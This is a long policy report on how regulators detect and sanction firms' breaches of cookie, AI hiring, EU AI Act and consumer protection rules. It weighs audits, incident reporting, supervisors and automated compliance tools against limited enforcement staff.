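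It is uncertain how well the improvement has lasted. A scan reported in Decision Marketing's *Most top UK websites still breaching cookie regulations* found that most of Britain's biggest brands had banners that did not block tracking. The scan may have used stricter tests or different sites, or some sites may have gone back to their old practices. The ICO plans to keep testing because it fears that sites will do so.

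According to CNIL's *Cookies placed without consent* (2025), noyb complained about the publisher of Vanity Fair's French website in December 2019. CNIL ordered the publisher to comply in September 2021 and closed the case in July 2022, but new checks a year later found violations again. The site's "Refuse all" button did not stop it from placing new tracking cookies on the devices of visitors who clicked it. In November 2025 CNIL fined the publisher €750,000, counting the earlier order against it.

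Cheap detection helps most with repeat checks. A regulator that has already warned a firm can scan its site every month at almost no cost, and a firm that has received an order can hardly claim ignorance. But the scan has to test whether the site still tracks users after they refuse. If it only checks for a reject button, firms can pass the scan and keep tracking them.

Other firms have switched to "pay or okay" banners, which require visitors to accept tracking or buy a subscription. More than 99% accept. In August 2021 noyb complained about two German news sites that used these banners. Almost four years later, neither of the responsible authorities had decided whether the design was lawful, and the complainant took both authorities to court. By then Meta had adopted the same approach for Facebook and Instagram.

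## Laws on firms' use of AI and the staff to enforce them

Anyone with a browser can check a website's consent banner, but when software screens job applications, rejected applicants usually see only the rejection, and regulators see even less. Laws on firms' use of AI therefore rely on disclosure. They require firms to publish audits, notify the people affected or report incidents, and regulators have to find the firms that don't disclose.

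### New York City's hiring law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that screens job candidates or employees seeking promotion, since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law to make companies commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the law's duties and fines. An independent auditor has to test the hiring tool every year, and the employer has to post a summary of the results on its website. Candidates must get a notice explaining what the tool assesses and how to ask for a different selection process. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

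The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.67. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. New York's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.67 as long as it publishes the figure. The audit also ignores age, so the audit of a tool that rejected everyone over 60 could still show no disparity.

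Employers decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human judgment. An employer that weights the tool's score at 40% and a recruiter's rating at 45% is not covered. Swapping the two weights would bring the employer under the law, though applicants would notice no difference.

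### Employers that posted nothing

Researchers looked for the required documents at 267 employers and found 14 audit reports and 12 notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched more widely and had found 44 audit reports by early November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

These counts do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may use no tool, may use one in a way that falls outside the definition, or may be in violation, and an outsider cannot tell which. Software could search every employer's website for audits in an afternoon, but it could not tell these cases apart either.

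Employers may also have good reason not to publish their audits. Most of the published audits showed tools within the EEOC's rule of thumb, although other research suggested that many hiring tools fall outside it. The researchers thought that employers were posting the favourable audits and withholding the rest. An audit that shows bias could be used against the employer in a discrimination suit, so a lawyer might advise that breaking Local Law 144 is the smaller risk.

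Becker's condition shows when that advice is sound. An employer that posts no audit for a year faces at most $547,500 in fines for that one violation (365 × $1,500). If posting an unfavourable audit would bring lawsuits with an expected cost of $100,000, not posting it is cheaper unless the chance of the full fine is above 18%.

### One violation or seventeen

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the city's law on automated hiring tools and relies mainly on complaints. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. The figure comes from a December 2025 audit of the department's enforcement by the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog.

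This was partly because complaints got lost. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

But even if the hotline lost three quarters of genuine callers too, two complaints would imply only about eight attempts in two years. A likelier explanation is that people don't know they have anything to complain about. Applicants learn from the notice that software assessed them, and an employer that ignores the law doesn't send one.

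The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The department's reviewers had not used their own formal workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

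Nobody has established that all 17 possible violations were real. If they were, the department's review caught about 6% of them. If only half were, it still missed most of them. The review covered 32 companies from lists by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union of employers with audits online, so it could not have caught an employer that had published none.

More staff alone would not have fixed this. One employee who spent two days on each published audit could check about 110 a year, and Gerchick and colleagues found only 44. The department needed a better method of review and, above all, a way to find the employers that had published nothing. Detection therefore limits enforcement of New York's hiring law the most, which makes the law an exception among the cases described so far. Cheaper scanning of websites would not help much, because websites don't show what happens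 inside the company.

### The case for education first

Vilda Vera Mayuga, commissioner until the change of mayor, defended the department by telling the city council that the law had come with no new resources and that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination. *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) describes an "education-first approach", with public hearings on the rules and discussions with auditors, businesses and civil rights groups.

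There are good reasons for this approach. When the law passed, nobody had settled what a bias audit was, so fining employers in the first year for choosing the wrong method would have punished confusion more than misconduct. Strict enforcement could also have backfired. The department could see only the employers that had published an audit, so fines for flawed audits would have fallen on them while employers that posted nothing went free. Lawyers would then have advised their clients not to publish.

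The argument does not justify failing to check whether firms comply. The British cookie campaign was also gentle, but the regulator checked every website on its list. New York's department took the low number of complaints as a sign that little was wrong. In its reply to the Comptroller, it said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources as its reason for relying on complaints.

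The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more use of the technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the 17 potential violations the Comptroller's staff found, which left nobody committed to pursuing them.

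### More staff and more laws to enforce

The department has since changed direction. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, the main US agency against unfair business practices. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new Research and Analytics Division and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. In an October speech on AI, Levine stressed enforcing the city's existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

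*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026) reports that the department had 409 active staff in May against 561 authorised posts, so more than a quarter of the posts were empty. But the mayor plans to add 181 posts by 2029.

Levine called the budget the largest investment in the department's history. But the mayor proposed about $78 million, less than the $85.5 million the previous administration had ended up allocating the year before, according to City & State's *Mamdani has placed DCWP front and center* (2026). The council wanted $110.4 million.

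Levine said that the first 77 new posts would go to carrying out major new laws. The department now also enforces, or will soon enforce, rules on delivery workers' pay, hotels, street vendors and security guards' wages. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, who once ran the department, said that "bill after bill after bill" had gone to it until "it just reaches a breaking point".

Hiring algorithms get little attention in such an agency, because when a firm has not done a bias audit, there are no unpaid wages to recover and no workers waiting for them. In the same testimony, Levine listed $5 million from three delivery apps that had underpaid their workers and $1.5 million from fast-food franchisees over scheduling. None of the cases on his list involved a hiring algorithm, and *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, an August review of the law by the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026), mentioned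 no penalty under it. They warned employers not to assume that quiet enforcement means low legal risk, which is fair advice, though three years of it had given employers reason to think so.

A council bill from May 2026 would create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside the department, with an online portal for complaints about AI in hiring, housing, credit and city services. The office could recommend enforcement but not impose penalties. The portal would probably bring in more complaints, but this would help with hiring tools only if applicants could find out that one had assessed them.

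Since January 2026, employers in Illinois commit a civil rights violation if their use of AI has a discriminatory effect or if they fail to tell employees they are using it. The state has postponed the rules on what the notice must contain, but employers must already give it. From October 2027, Connecticut's law requires detailed notices but no audit. It lets courts consider an employer's bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim.

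That last provision may matter more than it seems to, because it gives firms a reason to look for bias that doesn't depend on how many inspectors the state has. A Connecticut employer that tests its tool, finds a problem and fixes it has evidence in its own favour, whereas a New York employer that tests its tool and publishes a bad result gives its opponents evidence. However, a firm that tests and does nothing would be worse off than one that never tested.

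### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to far more firms and splits enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. National market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems in use, including prohibited systems and those the Act classes as high-risk.

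On paper, the national authorities have the powers that New York's department lacked. They can monitor systems remotely, demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. They cover AI used for decisions in fields such as employment, credit, education and the courts. Days before the deadline, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them by 16 months. The changed dates in the table come from *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026).

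| Duties | Main enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | National authorities | February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | AI Office | August 2025, with the power to fine from August 2026 |
| Transparency, such as disclosing that content is AI-generated | Mostly national authorities | 2 December 2026, by Bauer's account |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | National authorities | 2 December 2027 |
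| High-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers | National authorities | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so no company can have paid a fine for breaching them. For general-purpose models, the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Who answers the complaint

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Countries with several authorities must also choose one as a single point of contact. By March 2026, the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Three of these, in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, were still awaiting final adoption of the national decision.

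By contrast, the law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* reports that every state has notified its authorities, which number about 2,000 and may include data protection, financial and judicial bodies. The two counts can both be right, since a state can notify dozens of existing regulators without having decided which one will be the point of contact. Neither count shows how many people work on AI at these authorities. A bank supervisor that must also enforce the AI Act without extra staff is in much the same position as New York's department was in 2023.

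Countries with a named contact were far more likely to respond to methane alerts. Based on the lists from spring 2026, the main bottleneck in the EU's system was the first review of a flag, because in many countries it was unclear who would do it. The lists may be more complete now. The Commission can bring a legal case against states that miss the deadline, but that also takes time.

There are reasonable arguments for the postponement. The technical standards for compliance were late, and a company selling the same hiring tool across Europe could have faced an active inspector in one country and none in the next. Waiting until authorities exist is better than imposing duties that nobody can explain or enforce.

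The delay weakens the next deadline, because firms now know that the date can move, and those that prepared for August 2026 spent money that their slower competitors saved. The delay will have been worth it if the authorities use the 16 months to hire and train people. Otherwise, the rules will start in December 2027 with the same staff shortage and somewhat less credibility.

### Proving that a human was really in charge

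Once the high-risk rules apply, proof is likely to be the harder step. Under Article 14 of the Act, people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too readily and override it. The Commission's draft guidelines state that adding a person who cannot in practice overturn the output changes nothing.

Bauer points out that a regulator cannot observe whether a person overseeing an AI system would catch its mistakes. It can see that a company assigned and trained someone, but that is a poor guide to the person's ability. He cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Misplaced trust in AI accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with its help.

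Suppose a hiring tool handles 10,000 applications and wrongly rejects 200 people. A trained reviewer reverses 50 of those decisions and misses the other 150. The company's records show an active reviewer with 50 reversals, but not the 150 missed errors. To find those, the authority would have to reassess applications itself. A random sample of 500 would include only about seven or eight of them, and the company could dispute each one. After a few weeks of expert work, the authority might have a case that a court finds weak.

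This takes much longer than checking that a document exists, so an authority short of staff will be tempted to check for the documents instead.

### Reports of serious incidents

The AI Act also requires companies to report their own serious incidents. A provider of a high-risk system must tell the national authority within 15 days of learning of an incident, such as a breach of fundamental rights, or within ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the AI Office instead. Because the first duty applies to high-risk systems, it will have little effect until December 2027.

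The two channels will probably have opposite problems. The AI Office deals with a small number of model developers, so it could read everything they send, even if they sent ten times more than it needed. National authorities will receive reports from the providers of every AI tool for hiring, credit scoring or marking exams. If the authorities fine firms for failing to report but never for useless reports, Takáts's model of the banks applies, and careful firms will report every glitch.

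Two US states have set up their own reporting channels for developers of the most advanced models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, and for them the maximum penalty per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

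New York State's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

With so few developers, neither state is likely to be swamped with reports. The main bottleneck is flagging incidents in the first place, because the developer decides whether something that happened inside its own systems counts as one. An employee or outside researcher might contradict the developer, but an official in the state's emergency office would struggle to do so alone. In California, the office that reads the reports is also separate from the one that can sue, so a worrying report has to pass from one to the other before it leads to any action.

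### Federal agencies that cannot fine a first offence

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, so regulators rely largely on general consumer protection law. *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes how a lack of funding from Congress limits the agencies that enforce this law, pushing staff to settle cases and avoid complicated ones. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had begun to impose tougher orders, has been "essentially dismantled" under the second Trump administration.

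The FTC also generally cannot fine a firm for a first instance of unfair or deceptive conduct, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of recovering victims' money. A first case usually ends in a consent decree, a settlement in which the firm agrees to change its conduct and accept supervision. Only a breach of the decree reliably exposes the firm to a fine.

In Becker's terms, the expected fine for a first violation is zero however good detection becomes, because a first violation carries no fine. If an AI monitor raised the chance of catching a first offender from 10% to 90%, the firm would have to stop sooner but could still keep what it had earned. A large fine for repeat offenders can stop the second violation without discouraging the first. Enforcement is limited most by the penalty itself, which neither monitors nor investigators can change.

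The decrees are often weak as well. They tend to require privacy programmes, new committees and outside assessments, but not changes to the product. Firms that break them usually get a modest fine and another decree, although Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 and Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in 2025. In their legal analysis, Cohen and colleagues conclude that firms treat enforcement as a cost of doing business, which corresponds to the persistent redesign in Jin's model.

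They would let agencies order specific changes to a product, as the consumer bureau did when it barred Goldman Sachs from launching new credit cards after failures with the Apple Card. They would also require firms to document how policy becomes code, so that investigators can trace a harmful design to a decision, and would pursue the managers and investors responsible. Several agencies would share authority over each field, so that if one decided not to act, another still could.

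Some laws on firms' use of AI would add to the shortage of enforcement staff. An agency that orders a redesign has to work out what the new design should be and then check that the firm built it, which takes engineers as well as lawyers. Agencies have avoided such orders partly because they doubted their own expertise and feared that judges would overrule them. Cohen and colleagues propose a new bureau to help agencies with this work, but admit that nothing in their plan can work without more money for enforcement.

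The White House has looked to outside auditors, whom leading AI companies have committed to hire by 31 December 2026. Auditors could find problems that federal agencies have no staff to look for, and federal experts could find others by testing models before release, in time to delay them. The response to a bad finding matters more, because a company can break a commitment without breaking a law.

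Much will also depend on who pays the auditors, since the ones whom Gujarat's factories hired and paid reported false figures.

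## AI tools that monitor how firms use AI

Software can test an AI system every day, read the records it leaves, or search thousands of company websites for missing notices, while a hired auditor may see a system only once a year. These checks cheaply raise the chance of detecting a violation, but whether anyone has to act on a flagged problem depends largely on who runs the software.

### Four kinds of monitor

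| Tool | Who runs it | What it flags | Who has to act on a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated audit, which sends a system many test inputs and compares the answers | The developer, the company using the system, or an outside researcher | Unequal treatment of similar people, unsafe answers, security flaws | The firm, if the law required the test; otherwise nobody |
| Scanner for notices and documents | Regulators, researchers, campaign groups | Missing or incomplete disclosures | Nobody, until a regulator opens a case |
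| Public incident database | Non-profit groups | Harm that the press or others have reported | Nobody |
| Agent that reads a firm's logs, the records of what its systems did | Usually the firm | Odd decisions, falling accuracy, security incidents | The firm, which may also have to tell a regulator |

To audit a hiring tool, a program could submit 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. If the tool prefers the man in 600 pairs and the woman in 400, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. This is better evidence of bias than a gap in selection rates, because both applicants in each pair have the same qualifications. Outsiders can rarely run such a test, though. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, point out that contracts and restricted access often stop independent researchers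 from checking what AI vendors say about safety and fairness. Developers don't face these barriers, and some already use one AI model to search another for flaws, according to O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*.

Scanners have the best-documented precision. The tool that checked European consent banners was right 91.5% of the time when it flagged a missing reject button. A scanner looking for New York's bias audits would be far less precise, because an employer with no audit online may not use a hiring tool at all. Only the firm is likely to know the precision of a log-reading agent, but it may be low, since similar software at banks persistently produces false positives.

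A firm that runs its own agent also decides how sensitive to make it. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, an alert could start the 15-day period for reporting a serious incident, which gives the firm a reason to make the agent less sensitive. A regulator that saw only the reports could not tell whether the system was safe or the agent had missed incidents.

### What 480 incidents reveal about internal monitoring

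In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to study what firms had in place when their systems went wrong. They narrowed 1,365 records to 480 incidents by keeping those from 2020 to 2026 and removing scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other cases that had little to do with how a firm managed its AI.

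They then used software to search each record for signs that the firm had met the requirements of the AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Words such as "recall" or "shutdown" counted as evidence that the firm had withdrawn the system.

Firms' own monitoring caught only 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits brought the other 456 to light.

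| | Caught by internal monitoring (24) | Found by outsiders (456) |
|---|---|---|
| Met the AI Act's monitoring duty at least in part | 87.5% | 5.3% |
| High or moderate alignment with the NIST framework | 95.8% | 58.1% |

Mumtaz and colleagues warn that selection may explain much of this gap. Firms that monitor their AI may be better run in other ways too. Firms may also fix problems they catch early before the public hears about them, so the 24 cases are probably not typical of what internal monitoring finds.

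Another weakness of the AI Act comparison is that the study judged the monitoring duty partly by how the incident came to light, so an incident caught by internal monitoring would tend to count as compliant almost by definition. The NIST gap is much smaller but more informative, because only one of the five NIST measures is about monitoring. The firms had not necessarily broken the law, because the Act's monitoring duty did not yet apply. The figures describe which precautions were visible to the public.

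The GDPR applied to 219 of the incidents, and in 92.2% of those the public record had too little information to judge whether the firm had complied. A regulator that picked a case from the database would have to start by demanding documents.

More encouragingly, firms appear to have recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of the incidents, typically after harm had occurred and outsiders had applied pressure. Bad publicity may therefore partly substitute for a penalty. But the database contains failures that somebody thought worth reporting, and an ordinary flag about an obscure hiring tool would probably attract much less attention.

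### Independent audits and customers who monitor less

Companies that buy AI may monitor it so little because they can't do much with what they find. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a vendor first chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much effort to put into preventing harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring produces evidence that can help the customer recover its losses, but it helps less if changing supplier is expensive, as it often is once staff and software depend on the system.

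A customer that is locked in to a vendor does little monitoring, so the regulator gets little evidence and the vendor has little reason to prevent harm. The vendor meets only the minimum standard of openness that buyers insist on. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance.

Independent audits help because the vendor does not control the evidence they produce. In the model, the vendor's effort, up to the point where no harm remains, is:

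effort = (penalty ÷ cost of effort) × (exposure from ordinary evidence + exposure from independent audits)

Exposure here measures how likely harm is to lead to enforcement. In Burnat and Davidson's illustration, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor makes no effort. The third row below applies their equations to a modest level of auditing, and the other rows are their own results.

| Setting | Audit exposure | Customer's monitoring | Vendor's effort | Chance of harm |
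|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is expensive | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Switching is cheap | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Switching is expensive, with modest audits | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 19% |
| Switching is cheap, with strong audits | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

Modest audits roughly halve the chance of harm. The customer's monitoring also falls by about half, because there is less harm to find. This slightly weakens the vendor's incentive, but Burnat and Davidson prove that it can never cancel out the benefit of the audits. With their numbers, an audit exposure of about 0.42 would end the harm however expensive it was to switch.

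A regulator that graded companies by how much they monitored their AI could mistake this improvement for neglect. The numbers are only illustrative, though, and the model doesn't account for customers forgetting how to monitor AI themselves. If customers disbanded their monitoring teams and a government later cut the audits, they might need years to rebuild those teams.

The formula multiplies exposure by the penalty, so audits that can never lead to a penalty produce no effort from firms. Audits that exist mainly for show add little exposure. Auditors' access and independence, and the enforcement that follows, matter more than the number of audits.

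### Supervisors assigned to one developer

The most intensive form of independent scrutiny would give each leading AI developer its own team of government supervisors. In a 2025 paper, Peter Wills argued for supervising developers, drawing on bank supervision. The US Federal Reserve, for example, had 15 to 20 staff assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies in 2014. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further by stationing inspectors at power plants.

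Such supervisors can demand almost any document, question staff and sit in on meetings without waiting for a report. At an AI developer, they could read the alerts from its internal monitoring, examine the tests behind a safety claim, and repeat any with surprising results. They could also monitor systems that the company uses only internally, which checks at product launch would miss. They might not need to work on site, since most of the evidence is on computers.

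Assigning 20 supervisors to each of six developers would take only 120 people, and fees from the developers could pay for them, as fees often do in banking. With so few firms, there is little risk of enforcement swamping. Wills would also let supervisors delay, change or reverse the release of a model, so the people who found a problem could act on it.

The main danger is that supervisors become too close to the company. They may come to share its outlook or hope for a job there. Much of their work is confidential, so outsiders would struggle to notice if they became lenient. Possible safeguards include rotating staff between companies and making them wait several years before joining one they supervised. Another problem is that the company would still select and organise much of what supervisors read.

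Regulators cannot assign supervisors to each of the many employers, lenders and landlords that use AI. Even two per firm would require 20,000 supervisors for 10,000 firms.

### Automating compliance

Making compliance cheaper may help when there are too many firms to supervise one by one. O'Keefe and Frazier, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, expect AI agents to take over much of the work that regulation requires. The agents could test systems, watch for incidents, train employees, and write and file reports. People would still have to do some kinds of testing, and software cannot shorten waiting periods set by law.

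Software that makes compliance cheaper would reduce what firms gain by breaking the rules. Suppose the 50,000 that a firm gained from a violation in the worked example was the cost of a safety check it had skipped, and software cuts that cost to 20,000. The sanction probability needed to deter the firm falls from 12.5% to 5%, so a regulator with a sanction probability of 10% now deters the firm without handling any more cases. This doesn't work when the violation itself makes money, as with a manipulative design, because cheaper testing doesn't reduce what the design earns.

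O'Keefe and Frazier also propose that some AI laws take effect only once software can do most of the compliance work, a condition they call an automatability trigger. Their example is a ban on unauthorised exports of AI models that would greatly help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The ban would start after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify such models. The test would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models, miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones, and cost at most $10,000 per model.

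Even a test that accurate would produce many false positives if dangerous models were rare. If firms tested 1,000 models and ten were dangerous, the test would flag about ten dangerous models and ten harmless ones. Experts could examine all 20, so a precision of 50% would not be a problem. But if firms tested a million models with the same proportion of dangerous ones, the test would flag about 20,000.

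O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a trigger can also come too late, if AI models develop dangerous abilities before there is software to detect them. They add that someone could use the test to deliberately train a dangerous model.

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest rewarding firms that properly use approved compliance software. Regulators might inspect these firms less often, or presume that they had complied unless there was evidence to the contrary, which would free up reviews for other firms. Under their proposal, firms that gave the software false or incomplete information would not get this protection, but identifying those firms would take the kind of investigation the scheme was supposed to save.

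Reports that are easy to produce can also burden a regulator, as Takáts's model of bank reporting predicts. A regulator that expects automated reports will therefore probably need its own software to read them.

### AI agents at Britain's financial regulator

Britain's FCA has a particular reason to want such software. It already regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms and, according to PYMNTS, is due to take over anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 more businesses. It would then oversee about 2.7 times as many firms, although checking a small accountancy practice for money laundering is a much narrower job than supervising a bank.

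*The Mills Review* (2026), a report to the FCA on AI in consumer finance, recommends what Mills calls an agentic supervisory model. AI agents would sort firms' submissions, compare the evidence with what the FCA expects, draft requests for more information and keep track of unresolved problems. They could also prepare supervisory actions, but a human supervisor would have to approve those actions. Mills advises against letting agents act by themselves while people only watch the results.

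He also wants the FCA to look for harm that no single firm can see. Suppose 50 lenders use the same credit model, and an update makes it wrongly refuse one applicant in 50. A lender that normally refuses 200 of its 1,000 monthly applicants would now refuse about 220, which could easily be chance. Across all 50 lenders, refusals would rise from 10,000 to 11,000, too large an increase to be chance. To spot this, the FCA would need every lender to send frequent data in a standard format. Mills expects smaller firms to need simpler systems or more time.

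The FCA's board has to decide on this proposal. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026), the FCA's chief executive, described a similar ambition for the wholesale markets, where the agency handles a billion rows of data a day. He said it was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" to help it tackle market abuse faster, but gave no figures for how much faster.

### Can AI increase enforcement capacity?

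Most of the models above treat enforcement capacity as fixed. If AI can read documents, organise evidence and draft legal papers, the same staff should be able to finish more cases. But measured gains at regulators are still scarce. The IRS's classification model let 14 employees move to auditing, a useful gain, but small compared with the thousands of staff the agency has lost.

A fairly small gain could still matter a great deal, because in the worked example, raising the number of reviews from 200 to 250 was enough to bring firms to the threshold of complying. Suppose the regulator has 24,000 staff hours a year, and each review takes 80 hours of reading, gathering evidence and drafting, plus 20 hours of judgement and discussion with the firm. One review in ten leads to a contested case, which takes another 200 hours of hearings and appeals. Reviews then take 120 hours on average, so the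 regulator can complete 200 a year.

Suppose AI makes preparation five times as fast, cutting it from 80 hours to 16. Firms also have AI, which makes objections and appeals easier to write, so more firms may contest the outcome. The table assumes that the AI monitor supplies the flags, that half the reviews still end in a sanction, and that the regulator wins its contested cases.

| | Reviews that firms contest | Average hours per review | Reviews a year | Sanction probability |
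|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI for casework | 10% | 120 | 200 | 10% |
| AI helps the regulator | 10% | 56 | 429 | 21% |
| AI helps both sides | 30% | 96 | 250 | 12.5% |
| AI helps both sides, more contests | 40% | 116 | 207 | 10% |

If firms don't change their behaviour, the regulator more than doubles its reviews and easily deters them. If they contest three reviews in ten, it only just reaches the threshold for deterrence, and at four in ten the benefit almost disappears. An agency can influence how often firms contest reviews by choosing strong cases and offering reasonable settlements.

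The extra review capacity is valuable only because detection improved first. The old monitoring produced 200 flags a year, so a regulator that could review 429 would have run out of cases. Better monitoring and faster casework are therefore worth much more together than either is alone.

The table counts the staff hours that hearings take, but hearings also need judges, whom the regulator cannot hire. Even if firms contested the same share of reviews as before, 429 reviews would lead to about 43 contested cases a year instead of 20. Without more judges, the backlog would move from the regulator to the courts.

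Firms can also use AI to redesign a practice more cheaply after a sanction, so a regulator may have to act much faster just to remain as effective as before.

### Decisions, proof and political will

When AI helps regulators prepare actions faster, officials have more of them to approve. A supervisor given 100 proposed actions in an eight-hour day would have less than five minutes for each. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, see a clear risk that people at regulated firms will rubber-stamp what AI suggests, and there is no obvious reason why regulators' staff would be less prone to this. Robodebt shows how much harm an agency can do when it sends demands without examining them. Thoroughly checking a sample of approved actions would reveal how often supervisors miss mistakes, but it would take some of the time that AI had saved.

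Fault may become harder to prove even as evidence grows, because several companies usually help build or run an AI system. Suppose a bank's lending agent wrongly refuses loans. One company trained the underlying model, another adapted it for lending, and the bank deployed it. The developer may have known of a flaw and not told the bank, or the fault may have appeared only when the parts were combined. The agent's logs would show the refusals but not who was responsible for them. Asking the AI to explain itself would not settle the matter either, since Reed and colleagues note that such explanations can be plausible without being true.

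The proposal would keep the firm that uses the AI primarily responsible and extend regulation to the companies that supply it. Microsoft funded the work, but this is little reason to distrust a conclusion that would put more duties on AI suppliers like Microsoft.

A simpler rule would make the bank liable for whatever its AI does, just as New York fines a car's owner no matter who was driving. The regulator would need to prove only the wrongful refusals. Banks would sometimes pay for mistakes they could not have foreseen, though they could ask for compensation in their contracts with suppliers. Reed and colleagues are wary of holding firms responsible for things outside their knowledge and control, and the law has usually avoided doing so. However, by removing the hardest step of proof, the rule might add more to an overstretched regulator's capacity than any software.

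AI also cannot make an agency want to bring a case. The number of cases the SEC brought recently fell much more steeply than its staff numbers. Mills advises the FCA to consider how serious a problem must be before it acts, so that closer monitoring does not discourage reasonable risk-taking. This is sensible, since better monitoring will turn up many trivial breaches, but a regulator under political pressure could use the same reasoning to ignore serious ones.

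Governments may also use the gains to cut spending, much as US Treasury leaders expect AI to offset some of the cuts at the IRS. In the example where firms contest three reviews in ten, AI raises the number of reviews from 200 to 250. If the legislature then cut the regulator's staff by a fifth, the number would fall back to 200.
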